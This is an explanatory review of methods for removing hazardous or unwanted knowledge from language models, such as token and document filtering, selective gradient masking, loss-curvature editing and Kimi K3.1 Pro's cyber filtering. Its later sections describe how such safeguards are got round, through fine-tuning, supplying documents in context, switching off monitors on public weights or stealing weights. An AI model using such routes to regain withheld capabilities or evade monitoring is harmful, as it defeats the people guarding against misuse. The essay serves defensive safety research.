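Bits saved carry more information about the subject. A model trained on medicine predicts medical text better than one that wasn't, but it is no better at predicting football scores. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this measure at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, as one of six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned or prompted a model with harmful documents, then flagged any document that this model predicted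 much better than an ordinary model did.

Two classifiers that judged documents by their content had the highest F1 scores, 0.96 and 0.94. However, the test documents were answers written by a language model, and the results didn't carry over well to real training data. When the researchers added the top-scoring classifier as a second step after the runner-up, the filtered model became slightly better at answering the harmful questions. They never trained a model on text filtered by bits saved, so that method's low rank is only weak evidence against it. Filtering by bits saved also requires a collection of harmful documents, so the developer still has to label text by subject.

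### How Rathi and Radford mark medical tokens

Rathi and Radford started with an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a topic a person could describe. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

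A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active there (four standard deviations above their average). A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active there at any level, and this step repeats until no more tokens qualify. This is meant to mark all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the training text would take too much compute, so they labeled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading forward and the other backward, because the words on both sides of a word like "virus" can determine whether it belongs to medicine or computer security. Its F1 score on web pages it had not trained on was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a general-purpose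 model. Neither the main method nor the variants in the appendices select tokens by loss or surprisal.

### What token filtering removed

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They either masked the loss on the marked tokens or removed the tokens, and compared the results with ordinary training and with removing whole medical documents.

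Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did. In experiments on models with 521 million parameters, where the share of withheld text ranged from 3% to 50%, token filtering could match document filtering's loss on medical text while keeping a lower loss on biology text. This is because medical passages are scattered through the data. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so document filtering removed the other half unnecessarily.

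The gap between filtered and ordinary models grew with size. For the largest models, ordinary training could reach the same medical loss as token removal with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and the same loss as document filtering with about 1/30. At these training settings, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The 1/7,000 figure is therefore less certain, because it probably extends the trend beyond the models that were trained.

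Loss on medical text can also overstate the effect of a method that directly prevents training on medical tokens, so the researchers tested the largest models on questions as well. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model on biology and about equally well on other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions scored 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the ordinary model's. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with loss masking replied that both involve temperatures below 0°C.

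They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers to see how quickly the knowledge came back. For comparison, they used RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with the ordinary one, while the model trained with loss masking needed three times as much. The difference suggests that a model learns something useful from medical tokens in its input even when it isn't trained to predict them, which fits the experiments in which a masked name could still act as a cue.

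Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, and it rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal result is surprising because one might expect a model without medical knowledge to be bad at recognizing medical questions, and so bad at refusing them.

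### What the marked spans imply

Rathi and Radford withheld whole phrases from training, including both their surprising and their predictable tokens. If knowledge of a subject were only in its surprising tokens, marking "catheter" would be enough, and "the" could stay in training. Rathi and Radford didn't compare whole phrases with keywords alone, so their results can't show which tokens mattered. Running the experiment outlined for the Hubble biographies on medical phrases would answer that.

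Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly worse as filters than those trained on token labels. So the exact boundaries of the marked phrases may not matter much, as long as the classifier learns the subject.

The results show that a developer can remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject without measuring surprisal. This is a problem for the intervention form of the claim, because a rule for choosing tokens by surprisal would have to match these results to be worth using, and nobody has shown that one can.

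Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some text improves a capability without stating any of its facts. A statistics textbook, for example, could help a model interpret a drug trial without mentioning any drugs. The classifier would leave the whole textbook in, and a surprisal rule would remove only the surprising words.

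A model can also learn a surprising amount from a little text. GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French phrases that occasionally appeared in the English pages it trained on. Similarly, a filter that removes only documents mainly about a harmful subject would miss short passages on that subject in other documents.

### Filtering whole documents

Document filtering is cruder, but researchers have tested it on larger models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological weapons. The researchers asked a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 relevant papers, and flagged every document with at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.4% of the main training data. Their weaker filter treated the main data the same way,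 but in the last stage of training it used a classifier to keep the flagged documents that were harmless.

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, when they chose answers by probability without seeing the options listed. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI's project summary, *Deep Ignorance*, reports a slight drop on a general knowledge test with the stronger filter. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

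Technical terms are often surprising, so they can help a developer find the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues used key terms this way, then removed all the surrounding text along with the terms. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether withholding only those terms would work.

This method removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

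At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues got a much smaller effect. Their filter lowered a model's accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. That removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but the advantage was small to start with. The choice of filtering threshold may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues chose one that caused no significant drop on any harmless test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much.

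### Confining a subject to removable weights

All of these filters depend on good labels, because the model trains as usual on any document a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to reduce the effect of such mistakes. They reserve a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject, and only those weights change when the model trains on text labeled as belonging to it. For some of the text labeled as harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

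What a model learns from mislabeled text also tends to end up in the reserved weights, because those weights already respond to the subject. The researchers showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of what the unlabeled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the model. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The share that leaked fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

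In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. At any given loss on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The table shows how much fine-tuning on biology each model needed to match an ordinary one.

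| Method | Steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 |
| Removing biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |
| Removing biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 |

The last three are close together, so the main difference is between acting during training and acting afterward. The other two studies also found that models relearn a subject about ten times more slowly if they never learned it properly.

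Shilov and colleagues also found that the model's higher average loss on biology came from moderate increases across many tokens, rather than enormous losses on a few. This is some of the best evidence that knowledge of a whole subject is spread widely, unlike the memory of a form letter. It isn't conclusive, because they compared overall distributions rather than individual tokens, so the increase may still fall mostly on technical terms. They also first corrected for artificially low probabilities, which may have removed some extreme losses. Finally, the test measures which tokens knowledge of biology helps the model predict, and these may differ from the tokens it learned that knowledge from.

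Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version of the method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that gives each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own set of extra neurons. Developers can switch each set on or off, so one training run produces 16 models. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a set worked about as well as filtering the training data. But the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

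### Removing memorized text without a subject

Loss-curvature editing doesn't use subject labels, so it comes closer to a surprisal rule. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) take a trained model and estimate how much its average loss on a large sample of text would rise if they changed its weights in various directions. The loss rises sharply when they change weights that many texts rely on, but barely moves when they change weights that only a few texts rely on. Because the second kind are the most likely to hold memorized passages, the researchers remove the parts of the weights that affect the average loss least.

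They applied this to three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of memorized web passages, and afterward it could recite 3.4%. On historical quotations that had played no part in the edit, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from a list of passages to forget did nearly as well on its own list (6.0%), but it left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit raised the model's perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, and its effect on other tasks varied widely:

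| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16 |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city. Accuracy fell most, by 78%, on rare facts such as the names of companies' chief executives.

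The edit is poorly suited to removing a dangerous subject because it removes rare details from every subject, including harmless ones, and keeps common knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A hazardous procedure written in ordinary words, or described in many documents, would probably survive. Choosing tokens by surprisal would likely have the same weakness. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls the method heavy-handed and notes that the researchers needed a small set of known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how aggressively.

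### A large model that kept most of its hacking skill

The filtered models so far have been small by current standards, but in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a much larger one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters and public weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot also removed such material from the model's reinforcement learning tasks.

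On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read code, find mistakes in it and run its own tests can work out many attacks without having studied them. This is a large-scale case of the problem Rathi and Radford warned about. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's coding ability, so it couldn't remove the programming text that supports both skills.

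Timing may be another reason. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. If Moonshot removed the material only from the later training data, the model had already learned from any of it in K3's training data, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late. Moonshot's published figures don't separate the two explanations or show how much text the company removed or how it chose that text.

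### Looking up what the model was not taught

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns in training. The model can still get the filtered information from a document pasted into the prompt or from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The models did poorly from memory but well when they could read the relevant summary. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness. Loss-curvature editing also barely affected the ability to use supplied text.

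This objection is especially damaging to a rule that withholds only surprising details, because a user would have to look up only the missing detail, such as the oven temperature in the bread recipe. If the model knows nothing about the subject, a user has to supply much more. The summaries in O'Brien and colleagues' test contained the answers, so the test mostly measured reading comprehension. Carrying out a long procedure from unfamiliar documents would probably be harder for a filtered model, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test that.

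Filtering can be combined with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled when the unwanted subject comes up. The filtered models with circuit breaking failed the questions even when given the summaries. But none of the combinations resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. O'Brien has also warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when it isn't, and expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

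Rathi and Radford reply differently, arguing that a model that hasn't learned a subject has to work through it step by step in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what is going on. This works only if the model writes its reasoning down and the developer can see it. A company that runs its own models can arrange that, but nobody can monitor a model with public weights once a user has downloaded it.

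A company needs monitoring even if it filters, so for a model that runs only on its servers, filtering is mainly a backup in case someone gets past the monitoring or steals the weights. Filtering matters more for public weights, because a user can switch off a monitor but has to retrain the model to restore missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harder part of retraining may be getting good data. The biology questions and papers they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require even scarcer expertise.

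### A rule that combines subject and surprisal

Surprisal could still be useful as part of a rule that also considers the subject. Such a rule would need a subject label, a measure of bits saved and a way of scoring whole spans instead of single tokens. It could withhold a span when both of these conditions hold:

probability that the span belongs to the forget domain > a

total bits saved over the span > b

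The reference would be a model trained without the forget domain, and the target a similar model trained with it. Here are some invented figures for medicine, with a cutoff of 5 bits:

| Span | Medical? | Bits without medical training | Bits with it | Saved | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Insert the catheter" | Yes | 24 | 9 | 15 | Yes |
| "Wash the wound with clean water" | Yes | 26 | 17 | 9 | Yes |
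| "The clinic is closed on Sundays" | Yes | 21 | 20 | 1 | No |
| "Plant cells have a rigid wall" | No | 22 | 15 | 7 | No |
| "The match ended 3–2" | No | 17 | 17 | 0 | No |

Without the subject label, the rule would withhold the sentence about plant cells, because a model that has read medical text also learns some biology. If it ignored bits saved, it would withhold the clinic's opening hours. If it scored tokens one at a time, it would miss the wound instruction, because its 9 bits are spread over six words.

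The hardest part is building the reference model, because that already requires a filter. The developer could reasonably start by filtering by subject, as Rathi and Radford did, then train two small models, one on the filtered text and one on everything, and use the difference between them to refine the filter for the full-sized model. Small models would underestimate the savings at rare facts, which a larger model might learn but they may not. For those facts, surprisal under the reference is a safer guide, since it is the most that any model could save. But it would bring back false alarms such as the clinic's opening hours.

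The benefit might be modest. Subject labels alone brought the medical models close to chance, so considering bits saved as well would mainly help the developer keep more harmless text. The rule also would not have helped Moonshot much, because ordinary programming lessons would not be labeled as hacking.

For cases like that, Rathi and Radford, and Chen and colleagues, suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the unwanted capability, whatever its subject. The developer would estimate how much each piece of training text improves a model's score on a test of that capability, then withhold the pieces that improve it most. These estimates take a lot of computation, and Yu, Wang and colleagues found that those based on gradients can overlook tokens the model has already learned.
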